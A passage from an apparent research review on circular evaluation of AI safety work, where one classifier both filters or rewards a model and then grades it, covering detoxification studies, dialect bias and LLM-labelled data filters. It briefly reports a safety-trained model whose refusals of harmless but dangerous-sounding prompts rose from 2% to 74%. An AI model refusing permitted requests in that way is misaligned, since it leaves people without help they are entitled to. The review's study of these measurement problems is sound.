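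Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The filter's verdict $\varphi$ is 1 for a response it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, and $\alpha$ is the share of responses it accepts. A harmful response that the filter misses has $\varphi = 1$, so filtering multiplies its probability by $1/\alpha$. If the filter accepts a quarter of responses, each missed one becomes four times as likely. In the example with 10,000 documents, A kept 89%, so the documents it missed rose only from 1.0% of the corpus to 1.1%. In *ThinkSafe*, the instruction to refuse reduces this effect if it leads the filter to accept more responses.

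False alarms are easiest to find at the filtering stage. Suppose A flags harmless sentences because they are in African-American English. One in six of the 1,080 documents it deletes is harmless, so a developer who read 20 of these documents would find about three harmless ones. But developers have little reason to read documents they have deleted.

Training leaves less evidence of A's mistake. The model has seen less of the dialect, and A's low rewards discourage it from writing in it. By the time of the evaluation, few dialect sentences may be left for A to flag. Someone who reads the flagged answers can spot the mistake if any of these sentences remain, but if none do, the score looks excellent. Hartmann and colleagues point out that after filtering with Perspective, a check with the same tool cannot reveal what the filter removed. A different kind of test can, such as measuring how well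 the finished model predicts text in the dialect.

### Why a filtered model's score does not fall to zero

The scores in the example were for a corpus, but developers score models, and a model trained on filtered text can still produce text that scores above the filter's threshold. Welbl and colleagues trained a model only on C4 documents that Perspective had scored at 0.05 or below. The probability that at least one of its 25 attempts got a high toxicity score was 0.41 on toxic prompts, 0.17 on non-toxic prompts and 0.04 without a prompt. For the same model trained on unfiltered C4, the three figures were 0.87, 0.44 and 0.16.

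There are several likely reasons. The model can combine words in ways that no training document did, and a toxic prompt makes a toxic continuation more likely. Some high scores are artefacts of the test. Welbl and colleagues point out that cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can split a harmless word and leave something that looks like a profanity. The filter may also have missed toxic passages in long documents. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text. If that limit already applied in 2021, and the team submitted whole documents, the filter never checked most of a long document.

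A circular score therefore still has some value. Perspective could still detect the kinds of toxicity it recognises in the filtered model's output, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.41 is evidence about those kinds. It is much weaker evidence about the kinds Perspective misses, which passed through the filter and would pass the evaluation too.

Pombal and colleagues measured how much filtering distorts a later score. They trained translation models on 80,000 examples selected from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three quality metrics. For translation from English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. Metrics from the same family tended to score that model highest too. Even so, most metrics scored filtering above random selection, so the improvement was probably real. The scores were unreliable mainly for deciding which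 filter was best.

Using a metric to choose among finished translations produced a larger distortion. Picking from 20 candidates with the metric COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU, an older metric based on word overlap with a reference translation, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. BLEU is crude, so its fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But a system that used COMET in this way was also judged by humans in a 2024 translation competition. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but the human judges did not.

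### The loop around Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxicity research as a whole became circular because researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then tested the models against Perspective's scores or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. As a result, they say, an error made in filtering is "confirmed when the model is graded", and a model that inherits Perspective's biases does well because the standard contains the same biases.

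RealToxicityPrompts fits this description because its sentences and metrics both depend on Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that Perspective's scores also determined which prompts counted as toxic. A hateful prompt that Perspective misses goes into the non-toxic group, and a hateful continuation of it may then pass as clean.

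DExperts fits less well, though Hartmann and colleagues also list it among the methods that learned from Perspective's labels. It steers a language model's choice of words with two smaller models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that human annotators labelled those comments for one of Jigsaw's public competitions. The method is related to Perspective through Jigsaw's concept of toxicity, but it did not learn from Perspective's scores.

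In the same study, Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with a method that used Perspective both to select training data and to score the result. This method trained GPT-2 further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective had scored as least toxic. This lowered the toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.36, but DExperts reached 0.13 despite its looser tie to Perspective. Human raters also picked DExperts as the less toxic model more often than the filtered one.

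Hartmann and colleagues argue a position and review the literature, but they report no experiment. They acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. The arithmetic supports part of that argument. In the example, A's second verdict on the 100 missed documents adds no information, so it does not confirm the first. They also make the stronger claim that the loop amplifies errors. Filtering alone barely does so when it removes a small part of the corpus, as the rise from 1.0% to 1.1% shows. Substantial amplification requires, for example, a filter that rejects most responses or a reward that makes missed harm more frequent.

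### Four similar problems

Test-set contamination occurs when a model was trained on the test questions or their answers. New questions expose contamination because the model cannot have memorised them, but they do not expose circular measurement. If a developer wrote 1,000 new prompts and had A score the answers, A would miss the same kinds of harm as before.

A model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training examples and does worse on others. A measurement can be circular even without overfitting. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a model on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective scores as the reward. It also tested the model on creative-writing prompts, where the toxicity probability, again measured with Perspective, fell from 0.61 to 0.02. What the model had learned clearly carried over to new prompts, but the measurement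 was still circular because the same classifier had supplied the training reward.

Goodhart's law, in its usual form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It concerns what optimisation does to the thing being optimised. In the example with 10,000 documents, the measurement was circular even though nothing had adapted to A when it scored the filtered corpus and A's errors had not changed. Goodhart's law can also apply when the measurement isn't circular. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites industry experience with search engines that developers tuned to a single relevance metric and that then did worse with users. The problem came to light because users' behaviour provided a measurement that was not circular.

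Some LLM judges give higher scores to text from their own model or its relatives. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared judges from four providers on 200 answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 11 percentage points higher when the judge came from its own provider. The evidence is tentative, since the 95% confidence interval of a related estimate included zero, but leaving out judges from a model's own provider changed the apparent ranking. This bias is separate from circular measurement, since a judge can have it without having filtered data or supplied a reward, and researchers have used Perspective in circular measurements even though it generates no text.

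### When the same classifier can be both target and metric

One defence of circular measurement is that it does no harm if the classifier is good. If the classifier's labels match people's judgments, a model that learns to score well on it really has become safer, and switching to a less accurate evaluator would only make the measurement worse.

Dietz and colleagues tested a version of this defence on search systems. Umbrela, a prompted language model, grades how relevant a passage is to a query. Its ranking of 60 systems submitted to a 2024 evaluation campaign closely matched the human assessors' ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84. (Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair.) Dietz and colleagues then reordered each system's results by Umbrela's grades and evaluated the systems again. Tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the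 top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human assessors' grades.

Reordering the results by Umbrela's grades had improved them by human standards, so Umbrela was a useful target, but it was no longer a good metric for the systems that had used it. Its earlier validation covered mostly systems that had not used it, and the result did not hold for those that had. The test is an extreme case because the same grades determined both the order and the score. A safety classifier used in a model's training has a less direct influence on the outputs it later scores.

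In Lu and colleagues' comparison of Quark with the original GPT-2, human raters found Quark's text less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%, which matches the direction of Perspective's scores. Quark's toxicity probability from Perspective was also 0.035, a tenth of the 0.36 for the model trained on filtered documents, but human raters preferred each of those two equally often, at 12%. The measures are not equivalent, since Perspective's figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations and the raters compared single texts, most of which were probably harmless, but the human ratings still don't support a tenfold difference.

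In other cases the defence seems to hold. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when reinforcement learning rewards misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers for the training reward and also scored the harmfulness of the final answers. A judge from another company, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rescored answers to 300 requests. The two judges agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and the comparisons between models were the same. But both judges used the same written criteria, so they shared a definition of harm.

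Switching to another evaluator does not always help. Pombal and colleagues tested how well metrics matched human rankings of translation systems. COMET did about as well as three related metrics, even though one of the systems had used COMET to choose its outputs.

Whether the defence holds depends on what the developer wants to claim. In the example, A flagged 10.8% of the original corpus and none of the filtered one. The developer can correctly claim that filtering removed a great deal of harm, but not that none remains. To claim how much harm remains, the developer needs to have checked the classifier on the trained model's outputs, including those the classifier passed as safe. The classifier must also miss little harm compared with the amount that remains. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful text is accurate enough to show that harm fell from 10% to 1%, but not that the last 1%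 has gone.

These checks are easier when the classifier measures something narrow. Readers can usually tell whether an answer is a refusal, so WildGuard's double role in *Safety for Whom?* is less worrying than it would be if it had judged harm. A larger danger was that a model can reach a high refusal rate by refusing almost everything. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous. Refusals on these prompts, also counted by WildGuard, had risen from 2% to 74%.

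## What the detoxification studies found

Detoxification means changing a language model or its training data so that the model produces less toxic text. Detoxification researchers were among the first to use the same classifier to detoxify a model and to score it, and several teams also asked people to rate the results. Most of the studies date from 2020 to 2023 and measure toxicity with Perspective. Their models, such as GPT-2, could only continue a piece of text and are far weaker than today's assistants, so the toxicity rates are now mainly of historical interest. The studies still show where Perspective and human raters agreed about the effect of detoxification and where they disagreed.

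### Early methods and their Perspective scores

Gehman and colleagues introduced RealToxicityPrompts and used it to compare ways of detoxifying GPT-2. The crudest was a blocklist that stopped the model from writing certain profanities and slurs. On non-toxic prompts, it lowered the toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation) only from 0.48 to 0.43. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which further trained the model on web documents with low toxicity scores, lowered the probability to 0.23. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 0.77.

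PPLM ("plug and play language model") appeared to do better still, at 0.17. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. PPLM was so slow that the team drew only 10 continuations per prompt, against 25 for the other methods, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, 0.17 for 10 continuations would correspond to about 0.37 for 25.

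DAPT's score is circular. DExperts is a partial check on whether such scores can fall for good reasons, because it learned from human labels. For every possible next token, the base model produces a score $z$, the model trained on non-toxic comments (the "expert") a score $z^{+}$, and the one trained on toxic comments (the "anti-expert") a score $z^{-}$. DExperts combines them before choosing a token:

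$$P(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the value that Liu and colleagues used, a token becomes much less likely if the anti-expert gives it a high probability and the expert does not. About 650 toxic comments were enough for DExperts to match the Perspective score of the strongest earlier method. In 240 comparisons with GPT-2, each judged by three crowdworkers, the raters judged DExperts' text less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's. Perspective's score can therefore fall because text has become less toxic, at least as Jigsaw's annotators understood toxicity.

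### Filtering C4 at three levels of strictness

Welbl and colleagues ran the most thorough of these studies. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, and three more on copies of C4 from which they had removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

These thresholds are very strict. The advisable range for content moderation is 0.7 to 0.9, and only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and deleted about 130 for every one that Perspective rated as more likely toxic than not. Most of the deleted text therefore had scores that were uncertain or indicated it was probably harmless.

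The team also tested screening the model's outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations, and their BERT classifier scored each one. The system returned the first to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table gives the toxicity probability according to Perspective.

| Version of the model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
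| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Unfiltered C4, outputs screened with BERT | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Filtered at 0.05, outputs screened with BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Screening outputs with BERT lowered Perspective's scores more than any of the filters that used Perspective itself, so a system can score well without using the evaluator's own weights. The comparison doesn't show which classifier is better, however, because Perspective was used to filter the training data, which affects the output only indirectly, while BERT was used to reject bad outputs one by one.

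Adding PPLM to the filter and the screen lowered the figure for unprompted text to 0.00. The best earlier results were 0.49 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones, and the combined methods improved on them about 6-fold and 17-fold, respectively. With scores this low, the team doubted that further improvement would be meaningful and turned to human raters.

### Where people agreed with Perspective

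For each version of the model, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens, trimmed to end on a complete sentence. At least three people rated whether each continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt, so a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt counted as harmless. High scores had become so rare that a random sample would have contained almost none, so the team included more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

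Every method lowered the average human rating of toxicity, and versions with lower Perspective scores mostly had lower human ratings too. Someone who used Perspective only to check whether heavy filtering had reduced toxicity on average would have gotten the right answer.

For the unfiltered model, people often agreed with Perspective that texts it scored above 0.75 were toxic. After strong detoxification, they judged most such texts to be false alarms, and the share of false alarms grew as the team made the methods stronger or combined them. This increase is expected as toxic texts become rarer. The estimates are rough because the sampling plan reserved only 15% of each set, or 45 texts, for this highest band. For the combination of all three methods, the team found only three texts to put in it.

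Some of the false alarms are hard to explain by any definition of toxicity. Perspective gave 0.95 to a text promising to teach the double bass and the bassoon in ten weeks, and 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale. Both texts came from the strictest filter combined with BERT screening, which was almost certain to produce such examples. BERT had already rejected the texts it classified as toxic, so a high Perspective score on what remained usually meant that the two classifiers disagreed. If the team had screened with Perspective instead, these two texts would probably have disappeared along with the real toxicity. The Perspective scores would have looked even better, with no odd high-scoring texts left to reveal the false alarms.

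High-scoring outputs were especially likely to mention an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all its outputs. It appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring outputs from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The share of high-scoring outputs containing "Muslim" rose less between the two models, from 3.9% to 11.7%.

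The 30.2% figure is the share of flagged outputs that contained "gay", and filtering had made flagged outputs much rarer. If their total number fell to about a seventh while the number containing "gay" stayed the same, the share would rise by this much without the model using the word any more often. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs containing "gay" and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The figure still shows that a large part of the remaining score depended on how Perspective treats one word. A developer who tried to reduce that score further would be teaching the model to avoid the word.

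### Prompts in African-American English

The same study tested whether detoxification worked equally well in two dialects. The prompts were tweets that a statistical model had classified as African-American English or as "White-aligned" English. Even before any language model was involved, Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a score above 0.5, against 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

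| | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (Perspective), unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability (Perspective), filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, unfiltered model | 0.11 (standard error 0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Average human rating, filtered at 0.05 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective still rated the filtered model as noticeably more toxic when the prompt was in African-American English. The human raters found no such gap in either model. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic evaluation can mislead.

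The human study was too small to settle the matter, though. It covered only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, and it averaged over single texts, while Perspective's figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations. If all 25 had equal and independent chances of a high score, toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 would correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of individual texts. The real rates are probably higher because toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, but a gap of that order is still far smaller than standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. The raters' results are therefore consistent with either a model that treats both dialects alike or one with the gap that Perspective reported.

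The case against Perspective is stronger because the team didn't remind raters that a text might be in African-American English. Earlier research had found that such reminders make people less likely to call a tweet in that dialect offensive. Any bias among the raters would therefore probably have widened the gap, but they still did not find one.

### What the filtered models could no longer predict

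Toxicity scores leave out what a model loses when a filter removes harmless text. To measure this, researchers check how well the model predicts existing text. The standard measure is the loss per token, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

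Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor.

The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90 on C4 documents that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. The filter was meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but it also raised the loss by 0.17 on documents scoring below 0.1, multiplying perplexity by about 1.2. Overall, the filtered 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's final word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

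Filtering also raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues tested Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds, none of them written to offend. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 against 3.412). Filtering created a disparity by raising the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had done best on sentences about Hispanic Americans, but filtering raised the loss most on those sentences.

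Only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English, and the unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in that dialect (5.53) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77). Filtering widened this gap by increasing the loss more on the African-American English tweets.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, screening ten outputs at a time, and GeDi, which steers word choice with a smaller model trained to tell toxic from non-toxic text. All four methods used Jigsaw's labels for Civil Comments as training data.

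PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. The team also varied the strength of GeDi's detoxification. With GeDi switched off, perplexity on African-American English was already about three times as high as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. At high strength it was almost 400 times as high, an extreme the team reached by deliberately increasing the strength. GeDi's default strength made perplexity almost infinite, so the team used a setting a hundred times weaker for its main comparisons.

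Some of the general rise in perplexity occurred because the methods were trained on news-site comments but tested on tweets. This affects both dialects, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The test may understate the damage for identity tweets. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the test set, which would also have removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged. A model trained on Jigsaw's labels would be expected to handle those tweets worst.

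Crowdworkers also compared text generated by each detoxified model with text from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found all four methods less toxic than GPT-2, but text quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi to GPT-2 on this measure only half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-aligned ones. Because four different methods failed in the same way, the team blames the labels the methods had in common, in which African-American English and mentions of minorities too often coincide with toxicity.

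Loss has a blind spot of its own, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a check on a toxicity score. Suppose a screen accepts a text $x$ with probability $c(x)$, which is never lower than some small number $\epsilon$. The screened model then produces the text with probability

$$p_c(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average acceptance rate. Because $Z$ is at most 1 and $c(x)$ is at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by no more than

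$$\frac{-\ln\epsilon}{n}$$

If the screen rejected all but one in 100 million of the model's texts about female actors, the model would almost never produce such a text. Yet its loss on a 500-token document about female actors would rise by at most 0.04. Welbl and colleagues, who derived this limit, conclude that a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small one is not evidence of fairness.

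### Perspective as the reward

The studies so far mostly used Perspective or a related classifier to select training data or screen outputs. Quark used Perspective as a reward. Lu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 85,000 prompts and scored every continuation with Perspective. They sorted the continuations into five equal groups by toxicity and put a marker for the group in front of each text. They trained the model to produce each group's kind of text when given its marker, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. They repeated this cycle many times, using the marker for the least toxic group to generate new texts, and used only that marker in the final test.

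On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035. The team also asked people which of two texts, one from Quark and one from another model, was less rude or disrespectful. (PPO, in the last row, is a standard reinforcement learning method that the team trained with the same Perspective reward.)

| Model compared with Quark | Its toxicity probability (Perspective) | Raters found Quark less toxic | Raters found the other model less toxic |
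|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

If DAPT is left out, the human ratings follow the same order as the Perspective scores. The closer a model's Perspective score is to Quark's, the smaller Quark's lead among the human raters, which falls from 14 percentage points over GPT-2 to zero over PPO. This is fairly good evidence that the reward taught Quark to write text that people also recognise as less toxic.

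DAPT does not fit, since the raters were evenly split despite the tenfold difference in Perspective's figures. Those figures depend on the worst of 25 texts, while the raters compared single texts. If every continuation from a given model has the same, independent chance of being toxic, toxicity probabilities of 0.360 and 0.035 correspond to roughly 1.8% and 0.14% of single texts. A rater comparing one text from each model would then see a text that Perspective scores as toxic in only about 2% of comparisons. Yet raters expressed a preference in 24% of comparisons, so they must mostly have been reacting to milder differences. They could split evenly on those even if the models differed greatly in rare, severe outputs.

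The DAPT result has other limitations. On a second set of prompts, taken from creative writing, raters preferred Quark to DAPT by 16% to 10%. DAPT's score of 0.360 was also a year old, because Lu and colleagues copied it from the DExperts paper instead of rescoring the texts. Pozzobon and colleagues later found that newer versions of Perspective rated DAPT as less toxic relative to the other methods, so the raters may have noticed something that the older version missed. DAPT and Quark also both used Perspective, though in different ways, so comparing them does not show what a separate classifier would have achieved.

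In another experiment, the team trained only on the least toxic group. This lowered the toxicity probability on the validation prompts from 0.035 to 0.014, but it also reduced the variety of the text, measured as the number of distinct word pairs relative to length, from 0.79 to 0.43. This version was the best of all by Perspective's score alone, but the team rejected it because they were also measuring fluency and variety.

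### A tutorial with an unexpected evaluator

Detoxification also reached practitioners through tutorials such as *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains widely used software for training them. The reward comes from a hate-speech classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, and the training prompts are those from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score above 0.3. Each model is tested by continuing 400 toxic comments from another dataset, and the "toxicity" metric in Hugging Face's evaluation library scores the continuations.

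| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 |

Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists the RoBERTa model that supplied the reward as the metric's default classifier. A reader with only these two documents would conclude that the same classifier both rewarded training and scored the evaluation, which would make the measurement circular.

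However, the published scores probably come from a Danish classifier applied to English text. The evaluation script that younesbelkada (2023) published in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* uses the same dataset, number of samples and text length as the tutorial. It replaces the default classifier with one that, according to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, detects whether a Danish text is offensive. The script also loads its own copy of the metric from Hugging Face, and this copy looks by default for "offensive", the label the Danish model uses.

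If so, the tutorial avoided circular measurement, but only by using an evaluator whose scores are hard to interpret. The Danish classifier was trained on social media posts annotated with the help of Denmark's public broadcaster. It may detect English insults that resemble Danish ones or that Danes use online, but how well it does so is unknown. Separate weights and labels make shared errors less likely, but they don't make a classifier suitable for the text it scores.

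The size of the improvement also varies widely. With 400 texts per model, the drop for the larger GPT-Neo is about five times its standard error. For GPT-J, the largest model, the drop is slightly smaller than its standard error, so the test gives no good evidence that detoxification worked. Hugging Face acknowledges that the gap is less clear for that model. Anyone who adapts the tutorial without changing the default metric would end up with the circular design.

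### Isolating the effect of reuse

None of these studies compared two otherwise identical models, one trained with the classifier that later scored it and one trained with an unrelated classifier. Their results therefore can't distinguish the effect of reusing Perspective from the effect of strong detoxification. Most of the high scores given to a model that rarely produces toxic text would be false alarms, even if the evaluator had played no part in detoxifying it.

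The missing experiment is simple to describe. Filter one copy of the training data with classifier A and another with an unrelated classifier B, keeping the same share of documents, and train a model on each. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the drops in the share of harmful outputs that A reports for the two models, relative to an unfiltered one. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the drops that human raters find. The effect of reuse is then

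$$(D_A-H_A)-(D_B-H_B)$$

The first bracket is how much A overstates the improvement in the model it filtered, and the second is the same for the other model. If A is simply a poor classifier, it will be wrong about both models and much of the error will cancel. Pombal and colleagues' translation experiment crossed filters and metrics in a similar way, so it could show that metrics favoured the models whose data they had selected.

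Several detoxification studies partly separated training from evaluation by using different classifiers for each. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained their own reward model on 1.8 million Civil Comments. It learned to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation as well as toxicity, so that it would be less likely to confuse the two. They report better automatic scores than earlier methods. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, the study followed the RealToxicityPrompts procedure, which uses Perspective for scoring. The reward model and the evaluator thus had different weights, but the reward model had learned from Jigsaw's labels.

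Welbl and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in an appendix. For each version of the model, they correlated the human ratings with the scores from Perspective and with those from their BERT classifier. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a classifier puts the texts in the same order as the raters and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Version of the model | Perspective and people | BERT and people |
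|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs screened with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.43 |

After filtering with Perspective, Perspective's scores agreed much less with the human ratings, while BERT's agreed almost as well as before. This is what one would expect if reusing a classifier were the problem. But filtering with BERT had the opposite effect. BERT's scores agreed with the ratings as well as before, while Perspective's agreed less, even though Perspective had not been used for the filtering.

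This may be partly because the team selected texts for rating by Perspective score and deliberately included many high-scoring ones. High-scoring texts from a detoxified model are mostly Perspective's false positives, so this selection would lower Perspective's correlation whichever classifier had been used for detoxification. The sample did not overrepresent BERT's mistakes in the same way. A fair comparison would need texts chosen at random, or chosen using both classifiers in the same way.

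Filtering the training data with BERT too would have supplied the missing model. But because BERT and Perspective share Jigsaw's concept of toxicity, the comparison could have measured only the effect of using the same classifier to filter a model's training data and score its output, not the effect of the shared concept.

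## Data filters that learn their labels from language models

Perspective and the BERT classifier learned from comments labeled by people. Newer data filters often learn from a language model's labels instead. The developer gives a large model a written definition of harm and has it label tens of thousands of documents. A much smaller classifier learns to reproduce those labels, then scores the whole corpus, which may contain hundreds of millions of documents.

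Developers train small filters on a language model's labels to reduce cost. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several filters at Anthropic. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best in testing, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a far smaller fine-tuned model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used less than 1% of their computing budget for filtering. A keyword list cleared 92% of their documents, so classifiers only had to process the rest.

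Two classifiers can now be related because the same language model labelled their training data. That model may also write synthetic training data or grade the finished model. Filters are also hard to compare when their labels come from different models. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), a new method of filtering web text for quality did better than an established one, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two methods used different language models to score the text.

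Two other projects share a classifier. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) built and released it, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a different corpus.

| Study | Source of the labels | Filter | What graded the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5-7B and a small classifier | HarmBench classifier (harmful answers), GPT-4o-mini (needless refusals) |
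| Minder and colleagues | As above | The *Safety Pretraining* classifier | Fixed-choice questions and jailbreak tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Examples labelled under a written constitution | Small fine-tuned language model | Answer key |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Expert-selected papers and Llama 3.3 70B | Keyword list, in some versions followed by a small classifier | Answer key |

### When the labelling model also sets the standard of accuracy

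Maini and colleagues had a GPT model score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Their abstract describes 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, while their methods section names the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They trained a small classifier on the labels and gave Qwen 2.5-7B the same scoring instructions. Each document received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores, which catches more harmful documents but wrongly flags more safe ones.

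The team tested the filter against held-out labels from GPT-4o-mini, which it treated as correct. The combined filter found 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, but it also gave at least a 1 to about a quarter of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0. Llama Guard 3 found only 10% of the documents scored 1 or higher. Part of that gap comes from different definitions, because the scoring instructions give a point for words such as "damn", while Llama Guard's list of hazards does not include mild profanity. This test measures how well a filter copies GPT-4o-mini, so it cannot be used to find documents that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

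Minder and colleagues later ran the classifier on 500 billion tokens of text. It gave 5.5% of them a score of 3 or higher, the level the team treated as harmful. False alarms did little damage to most of the team's models, because the team kept the flagged documents and added short moral reflections to them. A comparison model learned nothing from flagged documents, so it lost harmless text with every false alarm.

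People can set the standard instead, even if they label only a small sample. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, chose a filter for their fine-tuning data. Volunteers labelled a representative subset, and the developers tested several classifiers against those labels. They chose one based on Qwen3-32B and used it to label the full dataset. This classifier may still share errors with other Qwen models.

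The final safety results in *Safety Pretraining* are easier to trust than the test of its filter, because a separate classifier graded the models. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The team used the HarmBench classifier to measure how often each model complied with harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8%, and the one trained only on documents scored 0 complied with 43.8%, so filtering alone apparently made the model less safe. Adding flagged documents that Llama 3.1-8B had rewritten with explanations of their risks lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%.

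The team's proposed "data safety report card" for training corpora is partly circular, since it shows the filter's own scores. It also counts phrases from a list of harmful ones. This count doesn't depend on the classifier, but it is crude, since the list includes "suicide hotline".

O'Brien and colleagues retested the released models with GPT-4o as the grader. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of harmful answers. GPT-4o is closely related to the model that labelled the training data. If both missed the same kinds of harmful content, the filtered model would tend to look safer, so their relationship probably doesn't explain this unfavourable result.

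### Grading with an answer key

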